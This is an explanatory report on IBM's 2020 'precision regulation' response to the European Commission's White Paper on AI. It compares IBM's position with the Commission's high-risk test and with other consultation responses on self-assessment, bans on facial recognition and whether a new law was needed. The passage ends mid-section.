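# IBM's 2020 Response to the European Commission White Paper on AI

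## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and how did it consult?

In 2020, IBM sent the European Commission comments on its White Paper on AI, addressing how the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence. IBM's in-house policy group, the IBM Policy Lab, argued for "precision regulation", meaning binding duties that grow with the risk of a particular use of AI, rather than a single rulebook for the technology. The response is still worth reading because IBM wrote it while the Commission was designing what became the AI Act of 2024, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

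The Commission is the EU's executive and, with few exceptions, the only body that can propose EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend a proposal and decide whether to adopt it. Before proposing legislation, the Commission can publish a White Paper, a non-binding document that sets out policy options and invites reactions. AIhub's *European Commission releases white paper on artificial intelligence* (2020) described the document as the start of a process that could lead to legislation, and said it lacked specific details of how the EU would regulate AI. The White Paper contained no draft legislation, but it was more detailed than this description suggests, explaining in some depth which applications the Commission wanted to regulate and what it would require of them.

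The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has one half on investment and skills and another on a regulatory framework. IBM focused mostly on the regulatory half. The Commission estimated that investment in AI in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe, €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. It wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year to Europe over the following decade. Neither half of the paper covers military AI.

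EU law on data protection, discrimination, product safety and liability already applied to AI, but the Commission argued for further regulation because these laws had gaps and AI made them harder to enforce. Someone treated unfairly by an opaque system may be unable to prove it. General product-safety law covered products but not services, so in principle it excluded AI-based health or transport services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also dealt mainly with risks present when a product goes on the market, whereas software changes afterwards through updates or further learning.

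Another concern was that companies selling across Europe might soon face different rules in each country. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, running from no rules to a complete ban. Denmark had a prototype data-ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme. The European Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

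### The two-part test

The Commission proposed to limit new duties to "high-risk" AI applications. To count as high-risk, an application would generally have to meet both parts of a test, one concerning its sector and the other its use.

The first criterion was the sector. The law would contain a complete list of sectors where significant risks are to be expected, given what people typically do there. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security. It would review the list periodically and amend it where necessary.

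An application in a listed sector would count as high-risk only if people also used it in a way likely to create significant risks. To judge this, regulators could consider whether the application produces legal or similarly significant effects for a person or company, whether it could cause injury, death or significant damage, including non-material damage, and whether the people affected can reasonably avoid the outcome.

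The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment-scheduling system. Healthcare may well be a listed sector, so the system meets the sector part of the test. But a flaw in it will normally just cause scheduling problems and annoy some patients, which is not serious enough to justify legislation. The system therefore fails the use part and is not subject to the new duties, though existing law still applies. Software that recommends treatments in the same hospital would presumably meet both parts.

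The test has an obvious weakness in the other direction. Because the list of sectors is complete, a dangerous use in an unlisted sector would escape the new duties however much harm it could do. The Commission dealt with this through exceptions, that is, uses that would count as high-risk in any sector. It named two groups:

- AI for recruitment, and AI in situations that affect workers' rights, because of the importance of work to individuals and the EU's existing law on equality in employment.
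- AI for remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. Remote biometric identification means establishing who many people are, at a distance and in a public space, by continuously checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. Unlocking a phone with one's own face is authentication, which the Commission treated as a different thing.

The White Paper called such cases exceptional but left the list open, suggesting that other applications affecting consumers might be added. It set no threshold for "significant", and the sectors it named were only examples. Its discussion of human oversight for high-risk systems used the automated refusal of a credit card as an example, although finance was not among the named sectors. A bank therefore could not have known for certain whether its credit-scoring software counted as high-risk.

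### Duties, checks and a label

For applications that met the test, or fell under an exception, the Commission considered six kinds of mandatory requirement:

- Training data. Developers would have to train systems on data broad enough to cover the situations in which a failure is dangerous, and representative enough (of gender and ethnicity, for instance) to avoid unlawful discrimination. The use of the resulting products would also have to respect privacy.
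- Records. Companies would document how they chose their data and how they programmed, trained and tested the system. In some justified cases they would keep the data sets themselves. Authorities could then trace a bad decision back to its source.
- Information. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, would learn what it is for, under what conditions it works and how accurate they can expect it to be. Separately, citizens should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
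- Robustness and accuracy. Systems would have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attacks, including subtle manipulation of their data.
- Human oversight. The form would vary with the use. An official might have to approve any refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect, while for a credit card a human review afterwards might do. A driverless car might have a stop button, or its designers might make it stop by itself in poor visibility.
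- Special rules for remote biometric identification. Here the Commission wrote no rules. It recalled that existing law allows the practice only where it is justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards, and it promised a European debate on what circumstances, if any, could justify it in public places.

Each duty would fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. A developer can control how it trains a model but has much less control over how a customer uses it, so duties about use would go to the deployer. For a company like IBM, which supplies AI to other businesses, this division of duties mattered as much as the definition of high risk. The Commission also wanted the rules to bind everyone who provides AI-enabled products or services in the EU, wherever they are established, so they would cover IBM even though its head office is in New York State.

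The Commission thought that high-risk AI applications would need a prior conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. EU law already requires such checks for many products, and the Commission wanted to add AI to the existing procedures where possible and create similar ones otherwise. An assessment might involve testing, inspection or certification, and might cover the algorithms and the data used to develop them. The Commission suggested that "notified bodies", independent organisations designated by Member States, could carry it out. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the developer might have to retrain the system in the EU.

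The Commission itself acknowledged that an assessor cannot easily verify in advance that a company will give its customers proper information. It also recognised that a system that keeps learning after its release may change after passing, so it might need repeated assessments over its lifetime. National authorities would in any case keep the power to investigate products after they went on sale.

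The Commission suggested a voluntary labelling scheme for AI applications that were not high-risk. A company could display a quality mark if it chose to meet the mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, or a similar set written for the scheme. Once it used the label, it would have to comply with those requirements.

### The consultation

The Commission opened its consultation on 19 February 2020, the day it published the White Paper, and first set a deadline of 19 May. By March it had extended the deadline to 31 May, according to Cullen International's *Quick guide to possible new EU rules on AI* (2020), and the consultation closed on 14 June.

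Most respondents took part through an online questionnaire. The European Commission's results page lists its three topics: measures to support the development and uptake of AI, options for a regulatory framework, and safety and liability. A copy completed by AmCham EU (2020), which represents American companies in Europe, shows that the form began by briefly describing the White Paper and the accompanying report on safety and liability. Respondents could also submit a position paper, with the questionnaire or on its own, which gave organisations more room to explain their views.

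Published totals for the consultation differ slightly because they cover different kinds of submission. The European Commission's consultation page lists over 1,200 questionnaire responses, plus written input. The Commission's summary report gives a total of over 1,250, which combines questionnaires and stand-alone position papers. That figure appears in *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from AENEAS, a microelectronics industry association that took part. The larger total better represents the consultation as a whole.

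The Commission received far more position papers than the gap between those totals suggests. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies reviewed 408 of them for the Commission, along with 6,667 free-text answers to 18 of the questions. Most of these papers must therefore have come in as attachments. Knowing this helps when comparing IBM's response with the others. The Commission's summary report concentrated on numbers, and its headline percentages come from the questionnaire alone, so they don't reflect arguments that a company made only in a position paper. The percentages also describe only the people and organisations that chose to reply, not Europeans in general.

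The Commission's results page, dated 17 July 2020, has separate downloads for the final report on the consultation and the full feedback. *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020) states that the summary report also links to the contributions and the additional position papers. The archive may be incomplete because respondents could ask the Commission to keep all or part of a submission confidential.

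### IBM's involvement and the timeline

IBM was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up to advise it. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 that named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. More than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist later that year. The Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. It then drew on the guidelines for the mandatory requirements in the White Paper, so IBM's comments on those requirements in the spring of 2020 were partly about the work of a group it had belonged to.

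It is unclear how much influence the seat gave IBM. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reported that the company had advised a European committee of academics, experts and executives, which recommended avoiding unnecessarily prescriptive rules. IBM was asking for something similar, but so were many other companies, and the report does not trace the recommendation to IBM.

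A draft of the White Paper leaked in January 2020. It raised the idea of a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces, which several stakeholders immediately criticised and the Commission dropped from the final text, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Bloomberg also obtained a draft, and Brody and Carville reported on 21 January that the Commission was planning rules for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. IBM published its policy paper on precision regulation the same day, on the eve of a Davos panel that its chief executive was to lead. The White Paper appeared four weeks later, so IBM's paper was not a reply to it, though the direction of the Commission's thinking was already public.

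After the consultation the process slowed. The law firm Mayer Brown had expected a legislative proposal in the last quarter of 2020. In December, half a year after IBM's submission, Wahl reported that the proposal would come in the first quarter of 2021 at the earliest, and that the Commission was still considering four options, from a soft-law approach to a binding instrument. The Commission tabled the draft Act in April 2021, and its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presented the Act as the legal framework for the White Paper's "ecosystem of trust". IBM (2021) then sent separate comments on the draft, welcoming the risk-based approach and asking for adjustments. Three years later the EU adopted the Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission notes in a later proposal.

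| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The High-Level Expert Group, with IBM among its members, publishes its ethics guidelines |
| January 2020 | A draft of the White Paper leaks |
| 21 January 2020 | IBM publishes its policy paper on precision regulation |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes the White Paper and opens the consultation |
| 14 June 2020 | The consultation closes |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the draft AI Act |
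| 13 June 2024 | The Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act |

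## What did IBM mean by precision regulation, and what did it ask for?

A search did not find the text of IBM's submission, so the best guide to the company's position is *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper it published on 21 January 2020, nearly five months before the consultation closed. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the IBM Policy Lab from Washington and Brussels, wrote the paper. It is a fair guide to IBM's thinking in June 2020 because the company kept to its argument afterwards. IBM repeated the paper's three main principles almost word for word in a response to the UK's competition authority, written some time after July 2020, and linked to the paper in its 2021 comments on the draft AI Act. But the paper predates the White Paper, so it can't show how IBM answered specific proposals such as the voluntary label.

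The copy now on IBM's website is a later upload, but it appears to match the original closely. VentureBeat described the same framework and quoted the same opening sentences on the day of publication.

### Roles and risks

IBM had already used the phrase "precision regulation" for its views on illegal online content and facial recognition. It means that governments should write rules for particular uses of a technology, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. IBM took this position when several large American companies were changing their minds about regulation. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) compared the public positions of 24 AI companies and found that ten had published a view on government regulation. The American companies among them had mostly favoured self-regulation until 2018. De Laat attributes IBM's entry into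 the debate to the controversy over facial recognition. VentureBeat noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for AI regulation the day before IBM did.

IBM based its proposal on three "pillars":

- Accountability in proportion to the risk of the application and to each organisation's role in it.
- Transparency about where companies use AI, how they use it and why it reaches a given conclusion.
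- Fairness and security, which companies would confirm by testing for bias before deployment and again during use.

IBM distinguished "providers" from "owners". A provider contributes research, tools or APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another). An owner trains, manages, controls, operates or owns the model in commercial use. One company can be both. IBM wanted each duty to fall on the party with more control, which is better able to prevent the harm. The White Paper took a similar position a month later.

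To support this split, IBM cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but the sentence it quoted is only a recommendation that governments help AI move smoothly from research to deployment. It does not address who should be responsible for what. The practical argument about control is stronger. The split also suited IBM commercially. The company told the UK authority that the research firm IDC had ranked it the world's largest provider of AI software platforms for 2019. A company that mainly sells platforms would mainly be a provider, and many of the heavier duties would fall on its customers.

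The other half of the framework is risk. Every provider and owner would make an initial assessment of what the system is for, who will use it, how heavily the user will rely on it, and how much it does without human involvement. Unlike the Commission's two-part test, this assessment has no list of sectors, so it would cover dangerous uses in any industry.

Under IBM's proposal, companies would rate the risk of their own uses of AI. IBM set no threshold for high risk and named no authority to confirm the rating. It asked for detailed, auditable records only for uses the company had already judged high-risk. A bank that wrongly rated its software as low-risk might therefore keep few records that an inspector could use to discover the mistake.

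### The five duties

IBM proposed five duties for companies, most of which become more demanding as the risk rises:

- Lead AI ethics official. Providers and owners would each name someone responsible for trustworthy AI, who would answer for internal rules and for bodies such as an ethics board. Risk makes the least difference here. IBM wrote only that accountability must grow with the complexity and potential impact of the systems.
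- Different rules for different risks. For some low-risk uses a cursory appraisal would do. For a high-risk use, the company would carry out a second, more thorough assessment, document it in detail, make it auditable and keep it for a minimum period, whose length IBM left open.
- Disclosure. Companies would make the purpose of an AI system clear to consumers and businesses, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets. Low-risk and benign uses might not need the kind of disclosure that higher-risk ones do.
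- Explanation. This applies when a system makes decisions or recommendations that could significantly affect individuals. The system should be able to explain how and why it reached a conclusion, and organisations would keep audit trails of their input and training data. Owners and operators would also give users understandable information about matters such as confidence and errors. Systems with only trivial effects on people would fall outside this duty.
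- Bias testing. Everyone involved in developing and deploying a system would share responsibility for testing its fairness, robustness and security, and for fixing problems, both before and after it goes into use. Retesting matters most for high-risk uses and automated decisions. For many uses, owners would monitor the model continually, because further learning can change its behaviour.

Much of this resembles the White Paper's list of requirements, especially on records, information and robustness. The main exception is human oversight, which the Commission wanted to require for high-risk systems, whereas IBM counted human involvement as one of the factors that determine how risky a system is. IBM also did not propose a conformity assessment before sale. Its proposal would make high-risk assessments auditable but did not specify who would audit them or when.

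### Who owes what when a bank scores loan applicants?

Suppose a vendor sells a general modelling tool, and a bank trains it on its own records to score loan applicants. In IBM's terms, the vendor is a provider and the bank is an owner. IBM did not work through such a case, but the five duties it proposed would divide roughly as follows.

| Duty | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics official | Appoints one | Appoints one |
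| Risk assessment | Assesses the tool for its intended uses | Assesses loan scoring in detail and keeps auditable records |
| Disclosure | Makes the tool's purpose clear to the bank | Makes the system's purpose clear to applicants |
| Explanation | Keeps an audit trail of any data it used itself | Keeps an audit trail of the loan data, explains the scores and provides information on errors |
| Bias testing | Tests the tool before selling it | Tests the trained model before use, monitors it afterwards and ensures that its use complies with discrimination and consumer law |

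The bank would probably assess the software as high-risk. A refused loan can do serious harm, and if the software rejects applicants automatically, the level of automation and the bank's reliance on the software are both high. The rating is less clear if a loan officer reads the score alongside other information and often overrules it. The bank could then argue for a lower rating, and IBM did not say how much weight each factor should carry.

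The vendor has a harder time assessing risk because it may sell the same tool to a retailer that wants to forecast demand for umbrellas. IBM did not explain whether such a provider should assess every foreseeable use, ask each customer, or treat the tool as low-risk until someone uses it for something serious. Giving the bank most of the work on bias makes sense, since bias in a loan model may well come from past lending records that the vendor never sees. If the vendor had trained the model on loan data before selling it, it would have done some of an owner's work and would presumably take on an owner's duties too.

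The duty to explain is harder for the bank to meet, because it depends on what the tool can do. If the tool produces models that nobody can interpret, the bank may be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected her. IBM applied this duty to "any AI system on the market", which suggests that vendors should build in the ability to explain, but it never explicitly required this of them.

IBM's UK response gave examples of the different explanations people may want of an AI system. It said that a rejected loan applicant will want to know the main reasons for the decision and what she can do to reverse it, while a developer may want to know where the model is less confident. The confidence measures and error analysis that IBM listed in January would help the bank's staff or an auditor more than they would help the applicant.

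### Did IBM want binding rules?

IBM wrote in January that it was "past time to move from principles to policy", and it wanted disclosure to be a requirement. Its approach to bias testing was much softer. Governments could get companies to test well, IBM argued, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". It asked them to do three other things:

- Recognise existing bodies such as CENELEC, a European standards organisation, or NIST, the US federal standards agency, which would bring interested parties together to develop definitions, benchmarks and standards.
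- Support and help to finance testbeds, where companies, academics and affected communities could work out how to evaluate AI in controlled conditions.
- Encourage companies to adopt recognised standards and certification voluntarily, for example by offering "liability safe harbor protections".

A liability safe harbour shields a company from some or all legal claims if it meets certain conditions. Here the conditions would be following recognised standards and obtaining certification, and the amount of protection would depend on how far the company had done so.

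Relying on standards for fairness can be consistent with calling for regulation. Existing law forbids banks to discriminate, and IBM insisted that whatever discrimination law prohibits should stay prohibited when software is involved. On this reading, the law sets the obligation and the standards describe how to meet it. Fairness is also hard to write into a statute because people measure it in many ways. IBM's free toolkit, AI Fairness 360, contains a range of metrics and ten algorithms for reducing bias. A law that fixed one measure for every use would suit some of them badly, and a standard is usually easier to revise.

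But discrimination law mostly helps people after they have been harmed, and they have to show that the harm happened. The Commission gave this difficulty as a reason for new rules. A bank that ignores a voluntary standard loses only the possible benefit of a safe harbour. If a certified bank's model discriminates against the rejected applicant anyway, that safe harbour could limit what she can recover. IBM did not specify whether the protection would cover discrimination claims, so it's impossible to tell whether the proposal would leave her better or worse off.

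De Laat describes IBM's position as "hybrid regulation", in which states and markets set the rules together, and groups it with other companies' efforts to soften binding law. He takes certification to be evidence that a company complies with the law, which would mainly help the company with its regulator. IBM's wording suggests a stronger arrangement, a liability safe harbour, which would protect the company against claims from people it has harmed. De Laat credits IBM, Google and Microsoft with building useful tools for fairness and explanation, and doesn't regard the whole effort as merely for show. But he doubts that companies will adopt these accountability tools faithfully and completely while they remain voluntary.

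IBM asked for something firmer in its press release for the launch of the Policy Lab at Davos on 22 January. It wrote that "co-regulation" should reinforce bias testing for higher-risk uses, with companies carrying out the tests and the government making spot checks for compliance. The term is confusing because IBM's policy paper had used "co-regulatory mechanisms" to mean standards bodies like NIST, and publishing a benchmark is quite different from inspecting a company's test results.

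Spot checks are hard to square with avoiding new requirements, because an inspector needs a standard to check a bank against. If every bank with a high-risk system must meet a testing standard, that is a new AI-specific requirement. If the inspector can check only banks that have volunteered, careless banks can avoid inspection by not volunteering. The first reading fits the phrase "spot checks for compliance" better, and it would make IBM's position a real but light form of regulation. It would still be weaker than what the Commission proposed, because a spot check examines a sample of companies, while a prior conformity assessment would cover every high-risk application before it reached the market. IBM did not name an inspecting authority or propose penalties in either document.

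### What can the Morning Consult poll show?

IBM commissioned a survey from the polling company Morning Consult to support its case. In the policy paper, IBM reported that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "a precision regulation approach for technology", and that less than 10% in either region supported broad regulation. It also reported that 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported AI regulation.

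Neither the paper nor the press release gives the sample size, the European countries surveyed or the wording of the questions. The wording matters a great deal for the main result because "precision regulation" is IBM's own term. Most respondents would have needed a description before they could choose it, and one like "rules that target real risks without blocking innovation" would appeal to almost anyone. The figures also leave out more than a quarter of the American respondents and more than a fifth of the European ones, who might have wanted no regulation or had no opinion.

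The answers about specific measures are more informative, because people can understand an explanation or a bias test without knowing IBM's vocabulary. 74% of Americans and 85% of Europeans agreed that AI systems should be transparent and explainable. Required disclosure, which IBM wanted as the default, had less support. "Strong pluralities" favored it, meaning the largest group of respondents but not necessarily a majority.

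In the poll, about two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans supported regulations such as risk assessments, bias testing before deployment and telling people when a company uses AI to make decisions. This supports several of IBM's five duties, but not leaving bias testing to voluntary standards, since IBM itself described these measures as "regulations". If anything, the answers suggest that the public was readier than IBM for compulsory testing. They also don't favour IBM's framework over the White Paper, which contained similar measures.

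### Facial recognition

IBM had applied the same reasoning to facial recognition before the January paper. *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, by Hagemann and IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, distinguishes three technologies. Face detection finds a face in an image without identifying anyone, for instance to count a crowd. Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile. Facial matching compares a face with many others in a database, such as when police look for a suspect.

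Montgomery and Hagemann opposed "blanket bans" on the whole group of technologies. Their argument was that a phone and a police body camera shouldn't be subject to the same rules, and that city bans on government use could prevent emergency workers from identifying disaster victims. They proposed narrower rules:

- Organisations should generally obtain consent before using a face to authenticate someone, and the organisation that deploys the system should be responsible for getting it.
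- Shops that analyse customers' faces to tailor advertisements should give clear notice, so that people can walk away.
- The United States should add facial recognition to its export controls, especially systems that match one face against many.
- Police should disclose their use in regular published reports, and a human should check the results at appropriate points in an investigation.

IBM also supported bans, provided that they applied to particular uses, and it named mass surveillance and racial profiling. It did not define mass surveillance, however. Many people would apply the term to police cameras that scan every face in a shopping street, but IBM welcomed a proposal by the UK's Information Commissioner for a binding code on how police use live facial recognition in public spaces. Such a code would regulate the practice but allow it to continue. Live facial recognition is close to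 the remote biometric identification on which the Commission had promised a debate. IBM's published position in January 2020 therefore pointed towards conditions on police use, with a ban only for cases that it had not clearly described.

In June 2020, days before the consultation closed, IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition products. De Laat describes the decision more broadly, as an end to selling and researching the software. Around the same time, Amazon and Microsoft only paused their sales to police. The decisions came during the Black Lives Matter protests, but De Laat attributes them mainly to years of pressure from the American Civil Liberties Union and from AI researchers, who had criticised the software for racial and gender bias.

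The withdrawal removed much of IBM's commercial interest in how the EU would treat the technology. It was not a call for others to stop, and a company can leave a market while still thinking the law should permit it. IBM evidently considered the decision relevant to European regulation, because it cited the announcement a year later in its comments on the draft Act.

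## What did other respondents say about regulating only high-risk uses?

The Commission's questionnaire asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*, 42.5% of respondents agreed and 30.6% doubted it. IBM's precision regulation relies on a similar idea, though IBM wanted duties to rise gradually with risk and a few to apply to every system. The written responses are more useful than the percentages because they give reasons, many of which apply to IBM's framework as well as the Commission's.

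### Harms below the line

The Open Society European Policy Institute, the EU policy branch of the Open Society Foundations, ticked "Other" rather than yes or no (Valenti and Beltrà, 2020, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*). It argued that limiting regulation to high-risk uses would leave out important uses, as well as systems later moved to another sector. It wanted the law to cover every use that presents risks to people, with a separate regime for public authorities. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2020) also asked the Commission to broaden its risk-based approach.

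Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020), of the AI Now institute at New York University, gave examples in *Submission to the European Commission on "White Paper on AI"* of how hard it is to separate high-risk uses from others. A New York City task force on automated decisions had suggested that spreadsheets might deserve an exemption because they are so ordinary. But spreadsheets have also automated decisions with harmful results, and Kak and colleagues cited a case in Idaho. The Gale-Shapley algorithm, which matches two groups according to their preferences, causes little concern when it is used to place new doctors in training posts, but critics say it worsened segregation when New York City applied it to schools.

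The Gale-Shapley example is a stronger objection to the Commission's list of sectors than to IBM's position, since IBM also wanted to judge each use separately. Kak and colleagues kept a threshold too, but a much lower one than the Commission's. They would regulate any system that affects people's opportunities, access to resources, liberties, legal rights or safety. The spreadsheet example is harder for IBM to answer, because a company that considers a spreadsheet routine office software would give it only the cursory appraisal that IBM allowed for some low-risk uses, and might never find the problem.

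The digital rights group Access Now went further in its *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calling for a human rights impact assessment of every application. The developer or user would have to show that the system does not violate rights. Risk levels would be used only afterwards, to choose safeguards.

The obvious objection to assessing every AI system is that a full assessment of every spam filter would cost a lot and protect almost nobody. Access Now accepted that some assessments would find no risk to deal with. A short assessment might be enough in those cases. It would resemble IBM's initial assessment, except that Access Now wanted companies to publish the results as far as possible and let affected people contest them.

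DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents the digital technology industry, argued that existing law was enough for ordinary uses and that small companies already found EU rules a burden. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), a group of academics, accepted the high-risk limit for another reason in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published. They wanted to start by regulating uses where people's lives or liberty are at stake, make sure the system works, and then consider extending it. They also suggested adding more risk levels.

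Existing law applies to uses below the high-risk threshold, but it has gaps. Chander (2020), in *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set out the position of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. She noted that discrimination law does not cover grounds such as financial status, which matter in credit scoring and targeted advertising. Kak and colleagues added that data protection law focuses on individuals' personal data, while AI systems often draw conclusions from patterns across groups. These gaps weaken the industry's reply, although they could also be a reason to amend existing laws.

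### Who decides how risky a system is?

IBM's framework lets companies rate the risk of their own uses. Belfield and colleagues objected to self-rating because it would leave everyone unsure which rules applied. They also said the rating should ignore human control and internal governance, which an assessor should examine later. IBM counted human involvement among the factors that determine risk.

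The difference matters if a bank has a loan officer sign off on every credit decision to get a lower risk rating. Belfield and colleagues wanted the rules to address automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system's output without checking it. If the officer approves whatever the software recommends, the rating falls without any reduction in risk.

DIGITALEUROPE agreed with IBM on this point, arguing that the same application can be more or less dangerous depending on the oversight, monitoring and training around it. That is true, but an outside assessor could also take good oversight into account, and would have less reason to exaggerate it. Access Now pointed to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets organisations decide for themselves whether their data processing is risky enough to need an impact assessment, and called this a significant loophole.

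Belfield and colleagues also wanted independent centres to test high-risk systems before sale. A company must meet strict requirements before it builds a bridge, they argued, so the self-driving car that crosses the bridge should not face weaker ones. They gave three reasons for not trusting self-assessment:

- Small companies would be at a disadvantage if they had to build their own assessment systems.
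- Developers are often not experts in the harms their systems could cause.
- Self-assessment had failed at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon, and such companies should not be "marking their own homework".

Volkswagen is an odd example because it programmed its cars to cheat official emissions tests. The case shows that official tests before sale can fail too, which supports the group's further request for checks after sale.

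The industry mainly replied that new checks would duplicate existing ones. DIGITALEUROPE explained that medical device makers already submit technical documents to a notified body, and that most vehicle systems need third-party assessment before the vehicle goes on sale. It added that companies update software quickly, and that small companies might not be able to afford repeated assessments. Google's *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper* recommended extending existing reviews to cover AI. For high-risk uses outside existing rules, which Google thought were probably rare, companies would assess themselves under official guidance and could face further scrutiny after launch.

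This is convincing for cars and medical devices, and the Commission had already said that it would use existing procedures where possible. It is much less convincing for loan scoring or recruitment, which have no equivalent product check to extend. DIGITALEUROPE wanted any new assessments to be self-assessments, required only where there was a serious risk to health and safety. It also wanted to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk. A refused loan usually threatens neither health nor safety, so the bank probably wouldn't have to do the new assessment. Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep immaterial damage in the definition so that it would cover serious economic loss and discrimination.

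IBM's January 2020 documents are closer to the industry's position than to that of Belfield and colleagues because they propose no assessment before sale. However, IBM's spot checks could go further than DIGITALEUROPE's proposal that authorities request documents when they suspect a breach. DIGITALEUROPE did not necessarily represent IBM's views, since its member list included Red Hat, which IBM had bought in 2019, but not IBM.

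### Uses to ban outright

Access Now argued that a ban is necessary where reducing the risk is not enough and no remedy or safeguard could fix the problem. It proposed identifying such uses with the human rights test of necessity and proportionality. Its list of such uses included indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces, general scoring of citizens, AI that alone decides who receives essential public services, and autonomous lethal weapons. Chander's list for EDRi is almost the same, partly because Access Now helped to prepare her paper.

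Access Now opposed mass surveillance however accurate the technology became, because a more accurate system identifies more people. Regulation by risk usually assumes that a company can make a use acceptable with enough testing and oversight, so this objection challenges IBM's position more deeply than the argument about which uses count as high-risk.

Bans can also cover more than their supporters intend. Access Now's list includes AI that predicts people's behaviour from their past behaviour or other characteristics and has significant effects on them. Access Now gave predictive policing as an example, but read literally, the ban would also cover a bank's loan-scoring software, which predicts behaviour from a person's record and can lead to a refusal that significantly affects them. Chander listed only "predictive policing", which avoids the problem.

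Other critics of facial recognition wanted different restrictions. Valenti and Beltrà said public spaces should never have biometric identification systems. Belfield and colleagues preferred a moratorium until the EU had specific rules. Kak and colleagues wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in areas such as policing, education and employment, and a ban on using emotion recognition for important decisions because its scientific basis is contested.

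DIGITALEUROPE replied that facial recognition can help to find missing children and that the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already restrict its misuse. IBM similarly objected to blanket bans, but that objection doesn't really apply to a ban on indiscriminate surveillance, which would still let people unlock their phones with their faces. Since IBM also supported banning mass surveillance, it probably disagreed with the rights groups over live police cameras.

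EDRi also questioned whether IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition would protect anyone in Europe. In *IBM's facial recognition*, EDRi describes letters it exchanged with IBM after the consultation closed. On 25 June 2020 EDRi asked IBM fifteen questions, including which contracts would end, what "general purpose" meant and whether the decision applied outside the United States. IBM's chief privacy officer sent a one-page reply on 8 July that, according to EDRi, answered none of them.

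EDRi concluded that public relations motivated IBM's withdrawal. A vague letter is weak evidence of a motive, and IBM may have had legal or commercial reasons for saying little. But EDRi's case for a law does not depend on IBM's motive. IBM can withdraw its promise, which does not bind other suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC. Outsiders also can't check a promise without knowing which products it covers.

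### Did the EU need a new law at all?

Some respondents thought the Commission was already going too far. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, saw no need in principle for an AI-specific law. It argued that existing law applies whatever technology a company uses, that AI has no agreed definition, and that rules for particular sectors could fill any gaps. It also said that the high fixed costs of compliance are hardest on start-ups and small companies. Only 6% of German companies with more than 20 employees were using AI.

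Bitkom objected that checking a system for discrimination may require personal data about the people it affects, which data protection law often prevents companies from collecting. A bank carrying out IBM's bias tests could have the same difficulty. This is a reason to clarify what data companies may use for testing, but it does not show that testing is unnecessary.

Bitkom accepted that if the EU did legislate, it could reasonably limit strict duties to certain uses in certain sectors. It warned that assessing uses in every sector, without a list of sectors, could become very complex and bureaucratic. IBM proposed something close to this all-sector assessment, so precision regulation had potential critics within the industry as well as among rights groups.

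In a narrower complaint, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the proposed conformity checks "onerous and counterproductive" (Chivot, *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper*). It also criticised the Commission for embracing the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harm before they have full proof. It asked for a proportionate approach, which would be compatible with a lighter law. *Stakeholders weigh in on EU's future AI plans* (Stolton, 2020) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association similarly warned against "lengthy, bureaucratic approval processes".

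Digital Watch reports that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% wanted changes to existing legislation and 3% found current legislation sufficient. A slim majority of companies also saw a need for new legislation on high-risk AI, according to Science|Business. Unlike Bitkom's position, IBM's January policy paper calls for regulation, but the two are similar on bias testing.

### How far apart were companies and other respondents?

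Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used the questionnaire to compare businesses with other organisations. They kept 505 of the 1,216 contributions, after removing 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens.

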